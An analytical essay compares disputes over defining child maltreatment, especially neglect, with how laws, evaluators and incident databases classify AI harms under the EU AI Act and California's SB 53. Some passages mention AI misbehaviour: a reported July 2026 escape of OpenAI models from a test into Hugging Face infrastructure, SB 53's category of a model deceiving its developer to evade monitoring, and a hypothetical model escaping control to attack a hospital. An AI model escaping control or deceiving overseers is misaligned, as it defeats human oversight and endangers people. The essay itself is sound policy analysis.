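# Agreeing on a taxonomy of AI harms, with evidence from child-maltreatment definitions

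## Who classifies child abuse and AI harms, and for what purpose

A taxonomy of AI harms is an ordered set of categories for the damage that artificial intelligence systems do to people, property or the environment, with rules for placing cases in them. Organisations that test AI models use one list, laws that require companies to report accidents contain others, and the public databases that collect news of AI failures have their own. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found little consistency among the main definitions, taxonomies and reporting rules, which makes it hard to compare incidents or learn from large numbers of them. The question is whether the people who keep these lists could agree on a shared one. People in child protection have worked on a similar question for about fifty years.

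Child maltreatment means the abuse and neglect of people under 18. Abuse means harmful acts against a child. Neglect means failing to provide for the child's needs or to supervise, and professionals dispute whether the word abuse should cover it too. Social workers, judges, doctors and researchers all have to decide what falls under these terms, and there is a long written record of their attempts to decide consistently. The National Academies' *Identification and Definitions*, a chapter of a 1993 review of US research, quoted a complaint from 1977 that vague definitions affected every part of the field, and judged that two decades of debate had brought little progress. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *New Directions in Child Abuse and Neglect Research* (2014) found that the same problem still made it hard to know how common maltreatment is. So did *Current issues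 and challenges in the definition and operationalization of child maltreatment* (2023), a review of the literature from 2011 to 2021. The field still has no agreed definition, but researchers have measured the effects of not having one. "AI incident" is a newer term, which the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition many others now borrow, still described as "emerging" in 2024.

### Who classifies child maltreatment

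In the United States, a case usually starts when a teacher, police officer, relative or anyone else with a suspicion refers it to the child-protection agency. The agency first decides whether to look into it. Agencies take up about 60 percent of referrals, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, though the share ranges from 25 percent in one state to nearly all in another. A caseworker then visits the home, checks whether it is safe and clean, looks at any bruises, talks to the child and the adults, and judges whether the findings meet the state's legal standard. If they do, the agency substantiates the report, as agencies did in about 19 percent of the cases they took up in 2011. Most reports concern neglect and involve no crime, so the agency's finding is usually the only official one. The agency needs to decide whether to step in, and it can often do that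 without going to court because many families agree to a plan of services.

Courts decide cases where the family does not accept what the state wants to do. A civil court deciding whether to remove a child typically asks whether maltreatment is more probable than not, and it needs clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights. A criminal court, which may imprison an adult, needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS) gives the example of a child who alleges sexual abuse by a parent. A criminal court may find the parent not guilty, and the child-protection court may still rule on the child's future safety because it is deciding a different question. Lawyers have also been wary of definitions that are too exact. In the 1970s, the Juvenile Justice Standards Project drafted strict definitions under which sexual abuse would count only if it had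 seriously harmed the child. The American Bar Association did not adopt them, largely because opponents thought they would restrict judges' discretion, according to the National Academies.

Doctors see a smaller and often more serious set of cases. An infant with a broken bone cannot say how it happened, and only a medical opinion can distinguish an accident from an assault. The doctor has to diagnose and treat the child and, in the US, report any reasonable suspicion of abuse to the authorities. These tasks require different degrees of certainty, and even specialists disagree on how likely abuse must seem for a suspicion to be reasonable. Medical findings also cannot support a whole classification, because physical signs appear in only about 4 percent of sexual abuse cases, according to a figure cited by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

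Researchers want to know how common maltreatment is and what causes it. They do not have to act on any single case, so they can count acts that are too mild for a court to act on. The psychologists Aber and Zigler recommended in 1981 that researchers use broad definitions based on what the adult did, regardless of the outcome for the child. Many studies have instead used the agencies' findings as a convenient source of data. Kohl and colleagues explained in 2009 that if substantiation does not separate true reports from false ones, the unsubstantiated cases that serve as the comparison group will contain many real victims.

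Jud and Voll (2019), in *The Definitions Are Legion*, attribute much of the variety to these different jobs. Criminal law uses narrow definitions to exclude doubtful cases, while medical, psychological and social services use wide ones so that nobody in need is left out. If that is right, some of the disagreement is justified, and Aber and Zigler accordingly proposed separate sets of definitions for courts, casework and research. Ten years later, Cicchetti and Barnett expected the sets to converge as evidence about the effects of maltreatment improved, but the sets had not converged by 2019. Purpose also doesn't explain everything Jud and Voll found in Switzerland, where many agencies, including some highly specialised teams, had no written definition. Some of these teams said they shared an unspoken one, but Jud and Voll doubted that the members would give the same definition if asked separately.

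### Who classifies AI harms

An evaluator is a body, inside or outside the company that made an AI model, that tests the model for harmful behaviour and decides whether it fails. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. The testers send a chatbot single prompts that try to draw out a dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answer in 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to bad financial or medical advice. A group of specialised language models then marks each response as violating the standard or not, and people rate a small share of the responses as a check. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, from Poor to Excellent. These grades are based only on its responses, so it can do badly even if nobody has been harmed. Each test consists of one prompt and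 one response, so it doesn't cover harms that build up over a long conversation.

The developer, the company that builds the model, has to decide whether a particular use breaks its rules and whether a new model is safe enough to release. To judge use, developers run automatic filters over prompts and answers as they come in, send flagged conversations to slower and more thorough classifiers, and periodically review the logs, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. To decide on release, they may rely on an evaluator's work. Ghosh and colleagues list judging readiness for deployment as one use of their grades. A category that began as a heading in a test can therefore become a reason not to release a model.

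A regulator decides which events a company must report, and how soon. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must report an event that fits the definition of a "serious incident" within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. A doctor's duty to report suspected child abuse works in much the same way, because someone outside the authority classifies the event and is then legally obliged to report it to the authority.

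People who keep public records of AI incidents decide what to include and how to categorize it, mainly so that others can learn from past failures. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system had some part. Anyone can submit an entry, usually a news article, and human editors review it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database does not define harm strictly and that contributors need only give a "plausible argument" that some harm occurred. The OECD's monitor takes stories from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and thought that they drew on largely the same kinds of source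 but built their entries differently.

The AI Incident Database also hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. One sorts incidents by the harm done and another by the technical cause of the failure. Sidhu and colleagues think this may be useful. In their view, taxonomies that answer different questions can coexist, but conflicting legal definitions cause friction because legal definitions determine what companies must do. Their position is close to Aber and Zigler's case for separate definitions. In practice, though, anyone who wants a total has to pick one taxonomy, and so far nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole database.

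### Categories, thresholds and units of count

Two classifications of the same events can differ in their categories, their threshold (the level of harm, risk or proof at which a case counts) or their unit of count (what counts as one case).

In Switzerland, child-protection authorities and hospitals use different categories. The authorities have one for children who witness violence between their parents, and in the first national study of their caseload, this and parental conflict together accounted for 71 percent of protection orders. Jud and Voll report that the country's hospital child-protection teams do not record witnessing such violence separately, so the most common ground for an order has no category of its own in the hospital data. AI taxonomies also differ. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used one from DeepMind with six main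 groups, including misinformation and malicious use. Another, by Shelby and colleagues, has five groups, including one for poor quality of service but none named misinformation or malicious use.

The National Incidence Study, a survey that the US Congress requires, applies two standards with different thresholds to the same cases. The harm standard counts only children who have already been harmed, while the endangerment standard adds certain children who have not yet been harmed. Thresholds for AI harms differ in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself and the user ignores it. An evaluator would mark the response as a failure. The AI Incident Database could list the event as a near harm if somebody submitted it. The EU regulator would probably not class it as a serious incident, because the AI Act's definition requires harm to have happened.

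The unit being counted is easier to overlook. US agencies received 3.4 million referrals in fiscal year 2011, involving 6.2 million children, some of them more than once, so "cases of suspected maltreatment" could mean either figure. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, and found 12 matching entries. They used a language model to read the entries and estimate the number of harms behind them. The estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, mainly because two entries described a pattern across a whole service or several platforms rather than one person's experience.

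Each of these differences needs its own fix. A crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another, can help when two lists divide the same cases differently. It cannot fix a difference in thresholds, because if a database never recorded near misses, there is nothing to map. A difference in units can be fixed only if the records keep the smaller unit, as when a family's file lists each child.

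### Where the comparison breaks down

Child-protection law deals mostly with what parents and other caregivers do or fail to do. A caseworker starts with a particular child, a responsible adult and a relationship between them that the law already describes. AI harms often lack some or all of this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, separates harms to an individual from harms that reach children who never used the system, such as those who appear in synthetic media. Mengesha and colleagues give a more extreme case, a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the company eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern. Such a harm is ongoing and spread over many people, with no single event to report, and it is hard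 to measure. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, cite the argument that intangible harms are inherently difficult to assess, so different reporting schemes measure them inconsistently. Neglect is the closest equivalent in child protection, because it too can go on for years without a single event, and because an omission is harder to attribute to one person than an act. However, each case of neglect involves a particular child, whom a teacher may notice.

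Responsibility for an AI harm is also often spread across several companies. The company that trained a model, the cloud provider that runs it and the firm that built it into a product may each hold only part of the evidence. Reporting laws still place the duty mostly on these companies, which therefore have to report on themselves, unlike doctors or teachers who report a family.

The stages at which people classify also correspond only roughly between the two fields. Volunteers and editors who work from news articles lack a caseworker's access to the home, so an entry in a public AI database is closer to a referral than to a substantiated case. This difference affects any comparison of figures across the two fields. Evaluators have no real counterpart in child protection, because they can test a model repeatedly with the same prompt before it reaches the public, whereas a caseworker meets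 a family only after there is some reason for concern.

The most awkward difference may be how quickly the harms change. Definitions of maltreatment do change, and in 2012 legislators in 30 US states and the District of Columbia introduced 107 bills on the reporting of child abuse and neglect. But hitting a child or leaving a child unfed is much the same conduct as it was when the debate began, while new forms of AI misuse can appear within months. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on AI methods and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories often enough would prevent that, but one year's figures would then no longer be comparable with the next year's.

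## What counts as abuse, and whether neglect belongs in it

Official bodies disagree about whether leaving a small child alone is abuse. Almost all list neglect as a form of child maltreatment, but they attach different conditions to it, such as how likely the harm must be, whether one failure is enough and whether the parent must have acted on purpose. These conditions matter when, for example, a parent who means no harm leaves a two-year-old asleep at home and goes out for the evening, and the child is unhurt.

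### One evening under four definitions

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses "child abuse or maltreatment" as one term and includes neglect in it. Its definition, quoted in the review *Factors that inhibit reporting of child maltreatment among dental health personnel* (Hokstad, Virtej and Brattabø, 2025), covers physical and emotional ill-treatment, sexual abuse, "neglect or negligent treatment" and exploitation. The conduct must lead to "actual or potential harm" to the child's health, survival, development or dignity, within a relationship of responsibility, trust or power. A parent is responsible for a toddler, and a toddler left alone in a house for an evening could fall, choke or start a fire. Leaving the child alone therefore counts as abuse under this definition, because potential harm is enough and the parent need not have intended any.

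WHO's separate definition of neglect makes the answer less certain, and can lead to a different one about the same child. The definition comes from a 1999 consultation, and *The neglect of child neglect* (Stoltenborgh, Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn, 2013) quotes it in a review of how common neglect is. It requires that the failure of care cause harm or have "a high probability of causing harm". One evening alone exposes a toddler to serious dangers, but each of them is unlikely on any given night. The definition also considers the "resources reasonably available" to the family and requires parents to supervise only "as much as is feasible", so a parent with nobody to ask and no money for a babysitter might fall outside it.

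The definitions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in 2008 are the clearest in including neglect. Jud and Voll report that they cover single or repeated "acts of commission or omission" by parents and other caregivers that harm a child, could harm a child or threaten harm. The endangerment standard of the National Incidence Study similarly includes potential harm. The CDC divides neglect into failure to provide, such as not providing food or medical care, and failure to supervise, which covers the toddler's case. The parent's state of mind matters only in some parts of the scheme. For example, leaving a child with an abusive babysitter counts only if the caregiver knew about the danger.

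The CDC wrote these definitions for state and local health departments. Their use is voluntary, and agencies can change the data elements to fit their own systems, according to *Child Maltreatment Surveillance*, the CDC page that introduces them. An agency could therefore adopt the definitions and still produce figures that can't be compared with its neighbour's. Jud and Voll thought the CDC's general definition had broad support across several disciplines. But in 2019, eleven years after it appeared, they wrote in a description of practice in Switzerland that they knew of no definition in use that explicitly recognised supervisory neglect.

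England's definition has more force because it is part of statutory guidance, which tells agencies what they must and should do. The Department for Education issued a new edition in March 2026, according to *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), a briefing from the NSPCC, a children's charity. Kent and Medway's *Neglect* (2026), a chapter of local procedures last reviewed in May 2026, gives the national definition as "the persistent failure to meet a child's basic physical, and/or psychological needs". The failure must also be likely to seriously impair the child's health or development. The examples include failing to "ensure adequate supervision", which covers what the parent did. But a single evening is not persistent, so on a plain reading it is not neglect, though it probably would be if the parent went out every Friday.

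English social workers could still step in after the first evening. The law has a separate test of whether a child has suffered or is likely to suffer "significant harm". *Establishing the international prevalence of self-reported child maltreatment* (Moody, Cannings-John and colleagues, 2018) describes this test among the sources of official UK data. A social worker may fear what will happen next time even if there is no persistent failure to record.

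The hardest text to apply is the *International Classification of Violence against Children* (2023), which UNICEF wrote to make national statistics comparable. It sorts acts by what happened, whether or not a country's law forbids them, and covers violence by anyone, including other children and strangers. A draft that the UN Statistics Division (2022) circulated for a meeting on classifications defines violence as a "deliberate, unwanted and nonessential act or omission" that causes death or suffering or is highly likely to. The draft includes neglect as an omission of care, but slides from the same meeting list being deliberate as one of four characteristics that must all be present.

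A well-meaning parent's omission can be deliberate if the word describes the conduct rather than an intent to harm. This reading makes more sense, because requiring intent to harm would exclude nearly all neglect, including the case of the toddler left alone for the evening, and there would have been little point in including neglect. The parent chose to go out and knew that the child would be alone, so the omission was deliberate even though any injury would have been an accident. The case may still fail the next test, because the draft requires a high likelihood of suffering, whereas the CDC requires only potential harm. If the parent left to work a night shift, it is also unclear whether "nonessential" applies.

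Even on the broader reading, the definition seems to leave out some of what agencies now record as neglect. A mother who is too depressed to notice that her child has stopped washing has not chosen to neglect the child, nor has a father who cannot afford to heat the flat. Two statistical offices could reasonably classify such cases differently, and the classification is meant to remove that kind of discrepancy.

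UNICEF held a first expert meeting in 2018, ran two rounds of expert review and asked countries for comments in 2022. Early the next year, a draft, UNICEF's *International classification and operational definitions of violence against children* (2023), went to the UN Statistical Commission. More than 200 experts contributed, according to UNICEF's web page *International Classification of Violence against Children (ICVAC)* (2025), which also describes comparable data as still limited. This consultation is evidence of interest among statisticians, but it doesn't show that countries use the classification. UNICEF warned that the classification could not achieve its aims unless countries invested in applying it.

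All four bodies list neglect, but they would still disagree about this child. People drafting a shared taxonomy, whether of maltreatment or of AI harms, could agree on every category heading and still leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

### The case for counting neglect as abuse

One reason to treat neglect as abuse is that it seems to do as much damage as other maltreatment. Stoltenborgh and colleagues judged its consequences to be about as important as those of more active forms. *Is neglect different* (Murley, Gecer and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that links neglect, like the other types, to higher odds of depression, drug use and suicide attempts. Neglected children often grow up with other disadvantages, which could explain part of these associations. Still, Jud and Voll found no evidence for ranking the types of maltreatment by seriousness. In the research they reviewed,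 how badly a child fared depended more on the severity and duration of the maltreatment than on its type.

A second reason is that the parent owes the child the same duty in both cases. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the treaty UNICEF relies on, requires states to protect children from neglect as well as violence and abuse. An infant who starves because nobody feeds it is wronged as badly as one who is beaten, and is no more able to get help elsewhere. On this view, the definition should start from the child's situation, and the parent's motives matter later, when someone decides what to do.

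The types also overlap. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, a study of what follows a first report of neglect, notes that the parental problems behind neglect are often chronic and can come before physical or sexual abuse. An agency that disregarded neglect as less serious could miss an early warning of these other types.

There is some evidence that neglect goes unrecorded when people treat it as secondary. In a Swiss national survey, neglect made up 22.4 percent of newly reported cases, a low share by international standards. But the researchers could not place 3,846 of the 7,651 cases in any category. Jud and Voll think many of these were probably neglect, and that agencies had filed others under headings such as "difficulties in upbringing".

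These arguments make a good case that agencies should take neglect as seriously as abuse and be able to act on it, but not that one word should cover both. *Poverty and Child Neglect* (Jones Harden and Berger, 2025) reports that 74.3 percent of the children US agencies counted as victims in 2022 had suffered neglect, and more than 60 percent had suffered only neglect. If a headline total for "child abuse" includes neglect, readers who picture beatings will misunderstand most of the cases.

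### The case for separating them

Neglect is harder to recognise than a punch because it is an omission, which an observer can identify only by knowing what the child needed and what the parent could have done. Much of that judgement depends on the child's age. The National Academies give the example that leaving a three-year-old alone for five hours is clearly wrong, while leaving a twelve-year-old alone for the same time is not. Jones Harden and Berger cite a 2024 analysis of national agency data in which reports of physical and sexual abuse were more accurate than reports of neglect alone, whatever the state's rules on who must report.

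People most often distinguish abuse from neglect by intention. Makhoul Khoury, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Neglect of Children with Disabilities*, insist on a clear line between abuse, which they describe as deliberate acts of harm, and neglect, a failure to meet basic needs. Similarly, the definitions that Hokstad and colleagues adapt from a series in *The Lancet* use the word "intentional" for physical and psychological abuse but not for neglect.

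Intention to harm doesn't divide abuse from neglect. According to the National Academies, Susan Zuravin concluded in 1991 that most of the recent research definitions of abuse and neglect did not include it. A father who shakes a crying baby may only want quiet, but almost everyone would call the injury abuse. Parents can also neglect a child knowingly. Intention is still a good reason for a criminal court to treat two parents differently.

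Persistence is a better reason to separate neglect from abuse, at least for people who keep records, because a case of neglect may contain no single event. A system that counts incidents must either miss such a case or record it as an arbitrary number of incidents. England includes persistence in its definition of neglect. Physical abuse can also be hard to count by incident, though. A 1977 study that the National Academies describe accepted a single severe injury as abuse but required a recurrent pattern if the injuries were minor.

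Abuse and neglect may also call for different remedies. The welfare scholar Neil Gilbert distinguished two approaches to maltreatment. Some countries treated it as the conduct of malevolent parents, to be investigated and controlled, while others treated it as a sign that a family was under strain and needed therapy or money. By 2012 he thought the two approaches were converging. But Jud and Voll report that many professionals still hear the word "neglect" as blaming parents for their poverty. Several laws are meant to prevent this. Penn State Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Disentangling neglect from poverty* counts 29 US states that exclude neglect due to poverty from their definitions, and California has passed Assembly Bill 2085, which legally distinguishes hardship from neglect.

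How much these exclusions matter depends on how many neglect cases are really cases of poverty, and two recent studies bear on that.

### Whether recorded neglect is mostly poverty

In England, a local authority puts a child on a child-protection plan when it judges that the child is at risk of significant harm, and it records one main category of abuse as the initial reason. Neglect accounted for almost half of new plans in 2024–2025, emotional abuse for 37 percent, physical abuse for 8 percent and sexual abuse for 4 percent. Murley and colleagues asked whether plans for neglect are more closely linked to social conditions than plans for the other categories.

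The researchers used yearly figures from 147 local authorities between 2014/2015 and 2022/2023, covering nearly 99 percent of England's children. Their model compares each authority with itself over time, because lasting differences between poor and rich areas could distort a simple comparison. It also removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the pandemic. The researchers looked at child poverty, employment and an index of adult mental ill health built from antidepressant prescriptions, new diagnoses of depression and disability benefits. They left sexual abuse out of the main analysis because the numbers were too small.

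The table gives the change in the yearly number of cases per 10,000 children, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Child poverty up one percentage point | Adult mental ill health up one standard deviation | Employment up one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plans for neglect | 1.22 (0.22 to 2.23) | 5.28 (−0.49 to 11.04) | −0.04 (−0.34 to 0.27) |
| New plans for emotional abuse | 0.45 (−0.30 to 1.21) | 3.60 (−0.83 to 8.02) | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.22) |
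| New plans for physical abuse | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | −1.48 (−3.35 to 0.38) | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Children entering care | 0.61 (0.08 to 1.14) | 4.40 (1.06 to 7.74) | −0.17 (−0.33 to −0.01) |

Plans for neglect are the only type with a clear link to child poverty. The modelled difference is about 33,000 plans over the period, compared with a scenario in which poverty stayed at its starting level in each authority. Murley and colleagues caution against reading this as the number of plans that poverty caused.

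The contrast between neglect and the other types is less certain. The intervals for neglect and emotional abuse overlap substantially. Plans for physical abuse are much rarer than plans for neglect, at about 5 per 10,000 children a year against 28, so the same proportional rise would appear in the table as a far smaller number. Relative to those averages, the rise for neglect is about 4 percent, and the upper end of the interval for physical abuse is between 5 and 6 percent, so the data are compatible with poverty having a similar proportional effect on neglect and physical abuse. Earlier reviews found links of comparable size between poverty and several types of maltreatment.

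A plan also records a decision by a local authority. When poverty rises, more parents may fail to cope, or social workers may see more of poor families and judge them more harshly. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show that the families with plans were the ones who had become poorer.

In *What Does Child Protective Services Investigate as Neglect*, Palmer and colleagues (2022) examined the coded data and written narratives from a representative sample of 295 neglect investigations in California in 2017. Inadequate supervision came up in 44 percent of the investigations and failure to protect the child from somebody else in 29 percent. Only 14 percent involved physical neglect, which they defined as inadequate food, housing or hygiene, and which is the kind most likely to result from a lack of money. In 99 percent of the physical neglect cases, the file also contained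 another concern, such as drug use, domestic violence, mental illness, reported abuse or abandonment.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Californian agencies were investigating families merely for being poor. Exempting cases of material hardship alone would have removed almost none of the sample. However, the 99 percent figure rests on only about 40 cases (14 percent of 295). Child Welfare Monitor's *Neglect as poverty*, a blog post that welcomes the findings, also points out that the study did not separately count parents who left a child unsupervised because they could not get childcare. If the toddler's parent was at work that evening, the case would be among the 44 percent, and the published categories would not show that money was the problem. California's definition of neglect is also unusually broad, so material need might account for a larger share of cases in a state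 with a narrower definition.

The two studies can be reconciled. Poverty can increase neglect across an area even though almost every file contains a more immediate problem, because lack of money makes depression, drug use and family conflict more likely or harder to manage. Jones Harden and Berger similarly conclude from the US literature that income has a causal effect on maltreatment and agency involvement, and that the vast majority of families whom agencies see for neglect have other risk factors. A definition can reasonably exempt parents who lack only money, but the exemption will probably affect few recorded cases, and it will not remove the influence of poverty from the figures.

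### A definition for each purpose

Under Aber and Zigler's proposal, courts, caseworkers and researchers would use separate definitions, so they could reach different answers about the toddler without any of them being wrong. A researcher studying risk could count the evening. A caseworker could ask whether it was likely to happen again and perhaps help the parent find childcare, and a criminal court could decline to convict. Ross and Zigler had argued a year earlier, in 1980, that no single definition could do everything social scientists and service professionals wanted.

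The argument is persuasive because definitions affect families. Jud and Voll point out that too narrow a definition may leave children without protection or support, while one that is too wide may lead the state to stigmatise parents or violate their rights. Counting a family in a survey has no such effects. Swiss law is deliberately vague for a related reason. It lets the authority act when a child's best interests are threatened, without defining types of maltreatment, so that practitioners can take account of a family's ability to recover by itself.

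That discretion can produce very different case rates. Over three months in 2016, one Swiss region recorded 26 new cases per 10,000 children and another 107, although the regions did not differ much in wealth, unemployment or population. Jud and Voll attribute such gaps to local decision-making habits.

Different purposes can justify different thresholds, but they can't explain disagreement among people with the same purpose. Moody and colleagues reviewed research surveys in which people reported their own childhood experiences. In the UK studies, the share reporting neglect ranged from 5.6 to 77.8 percent. The surveys also differed in their samples and methods, so the range doesn't reflect definitions alone. It does show that a separate definition for research would achieve little unless all researchers used the same one.

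The main objection to Aber and Zigler is that figures collected under different definitions are hard to compare. UNICEF observes that health, education, welfare and justice agencies have each collected data to suit their own needs, and that definitions have multiplied as a result. If a hospital counts the toddler and the police do not, nobody can add their figures together or tell whether a difference between them reflects the children or the rules. This objection is correct, but it applies to unconnected definitions, and a crosswalk between them would partly answer it. UNICEF's classification includes one, in an annex that maps its categories onto the UN's classification of crimes. Jud and Voll, who explain the variety of definitions by purpose, also conclude by asking for a common standard from which people could knowingly develop more specific definitions.

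Where the definitions set different thresholds, records also need to include the facts each threshold depends on. The National Academies describe a questionnaire on family violence, the Conflict Tactics Scales, that asks about both mild and severe attacks so that researchers can apply a strict or a loose definition afterwards. A record of the toddler's evening could work in the same way if it gave the child's age, the hours alone, any earlier times the child was left alone, the parent's reason for going out and the childcare available. A statistician could then apply WHO's, the CDC's, England's or UNICEF's definition. If the caseworker had written only "neglect", the statistician couldn't tell which of these definitions the case met.

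## What laws, company policies and safety tests count as an AI harm

Suppose an AI model writes code at an attacker's request, and he uses it to break into a hospital's computer network and lock the staff out of their systems. A surgeon has to postpone an operation, and the patient dies. The EU's rules would probably oblige the model's developer to report this, while California's would not. The developer would treat it as a breach of its rules on hacking, and a safety test could record only whether the model writes that kind of code. As with the toddler left alone for an evening, people who agree that something bad happened would still classify it differently.

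### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
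- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list consists of outcomes, so it has no heading for hacking, fraud or any other way of misusing AI. Companies have to report only when one of those outcomes has happened, so they need not report what the OECD calls hazards.

Two groups of companies have to report incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, who report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, recruitment software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

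The first of these duties, Article 73, has little practical effect yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 73 probably binds few providers, if any. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

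The Act does not explain what makes a harm serious. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance (European Commission, *Article 73*, current text). It published a draft for comment on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The draft sets a low threshold for harm to health. Serious harm can include a longer hospital stay, a mental illness that stops someone from functioning day to day, or a noticeably longer operation if the extra surgery was necessary to prevent an impairment or a life-threatening injury. Property damage must leave the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5 percent of what it cost.

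For fundamental rights, the draft sets a higher threshold than the Act seems to require. The Act's wording covers any infringement of the relevant obligations, without the word "serious", but the Commission wants reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods, which closely resembles Mengesha and colleagues' case of the penalised postcodes. EU law therefore has a category for this kind of ongoing harm, but the provider still has to notice the pattern and report itself.

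A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. An attack on a hospital without backups could meet this test. If the hospital closed for a week and then recovered everything, the disruption might not count, even if the closure did more harm to patients.

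Under the draft, an AI system caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the incident. A faulty analysis of a scan counts as an indirect cause if it leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis that hurts the patient. Article 73 requires the provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of infrastructure. For a death, the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link, a standard close to the one that requires US doctors to report child abuse.

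Article 73 also doesn't require reports of some deaths that other laws cover. The provider of an AI medical device has to report an incident under Article 73 only if it infringed fundamental rights, since medical-device regulators already receive reports of injuries and deaths. This saves companies from filing twice, but it means nobody could count everyone killed by high-risk AI from Article 73 reports alone.

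For general-purpose models, the detailed rules are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it as a way of complying with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a signatory two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other outcomes. A signatory does not have to report near misses, though it may include data on them when it reports an actual incident.

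The five-day deadline is puzzling because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four outcomes, and under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over the code's. A breach that hurt nobody may therefore have a reporting deadline without being a serious incident. The question arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that event reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing, and it is unclear how the exemption applies once a model has left its test environment and affected real systems (MLex, 2026).

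The hospital attack fits the code fairly well. The developer would have five days to report the break-in and ten to report the death, counted from when it learned that its model was involved. The two-day limit would apply only if the damage was irreversible.

Even this case is uncertain, because the attacker might have got in without the model, and the patient might have died even if the operation had gone ahead on time. The Act also doesn't define "incident". The draft guidance, written for high-risk systems, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a model that competently writes the code somebody asked for has arguably not deviated. But under the code of practice, developers are expected to report any failure or circumvention of their safeguards that contributed to an incident, which would make little sense if deliberate misuse did not count.

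Whether a developer must report also depends on how much computation went into training its model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, although they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. If the attacker had used a small model that anyone can download, its developer would probably have no duty to report and might never learn of the attack.

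### The American state laws

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's own law, SB 53, passed that September and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

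SB 53 requires these developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is when someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this causes death or injury. The second is when the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. The third is when a "catastrophic risk" comes about. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report this fourth kind even if nobody has been hurt.

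The threshold for a catastrophic risk is much higher than for the EU's serious incident. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

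The hospital attack meets neither condition, since it killed one person and a human directed it. If the model had instead escaped from its developer and attacked the hospital by itself, the law could treat this as a loss of control, for which one death or injury is enough. One death would also be enough if the attacker had first stolen the model's weights and the theft had led to the death. The patient dies in every version, but California's threshold depends on how the harm came about, unlike the EU's code, which is based mainly on the harm itself.

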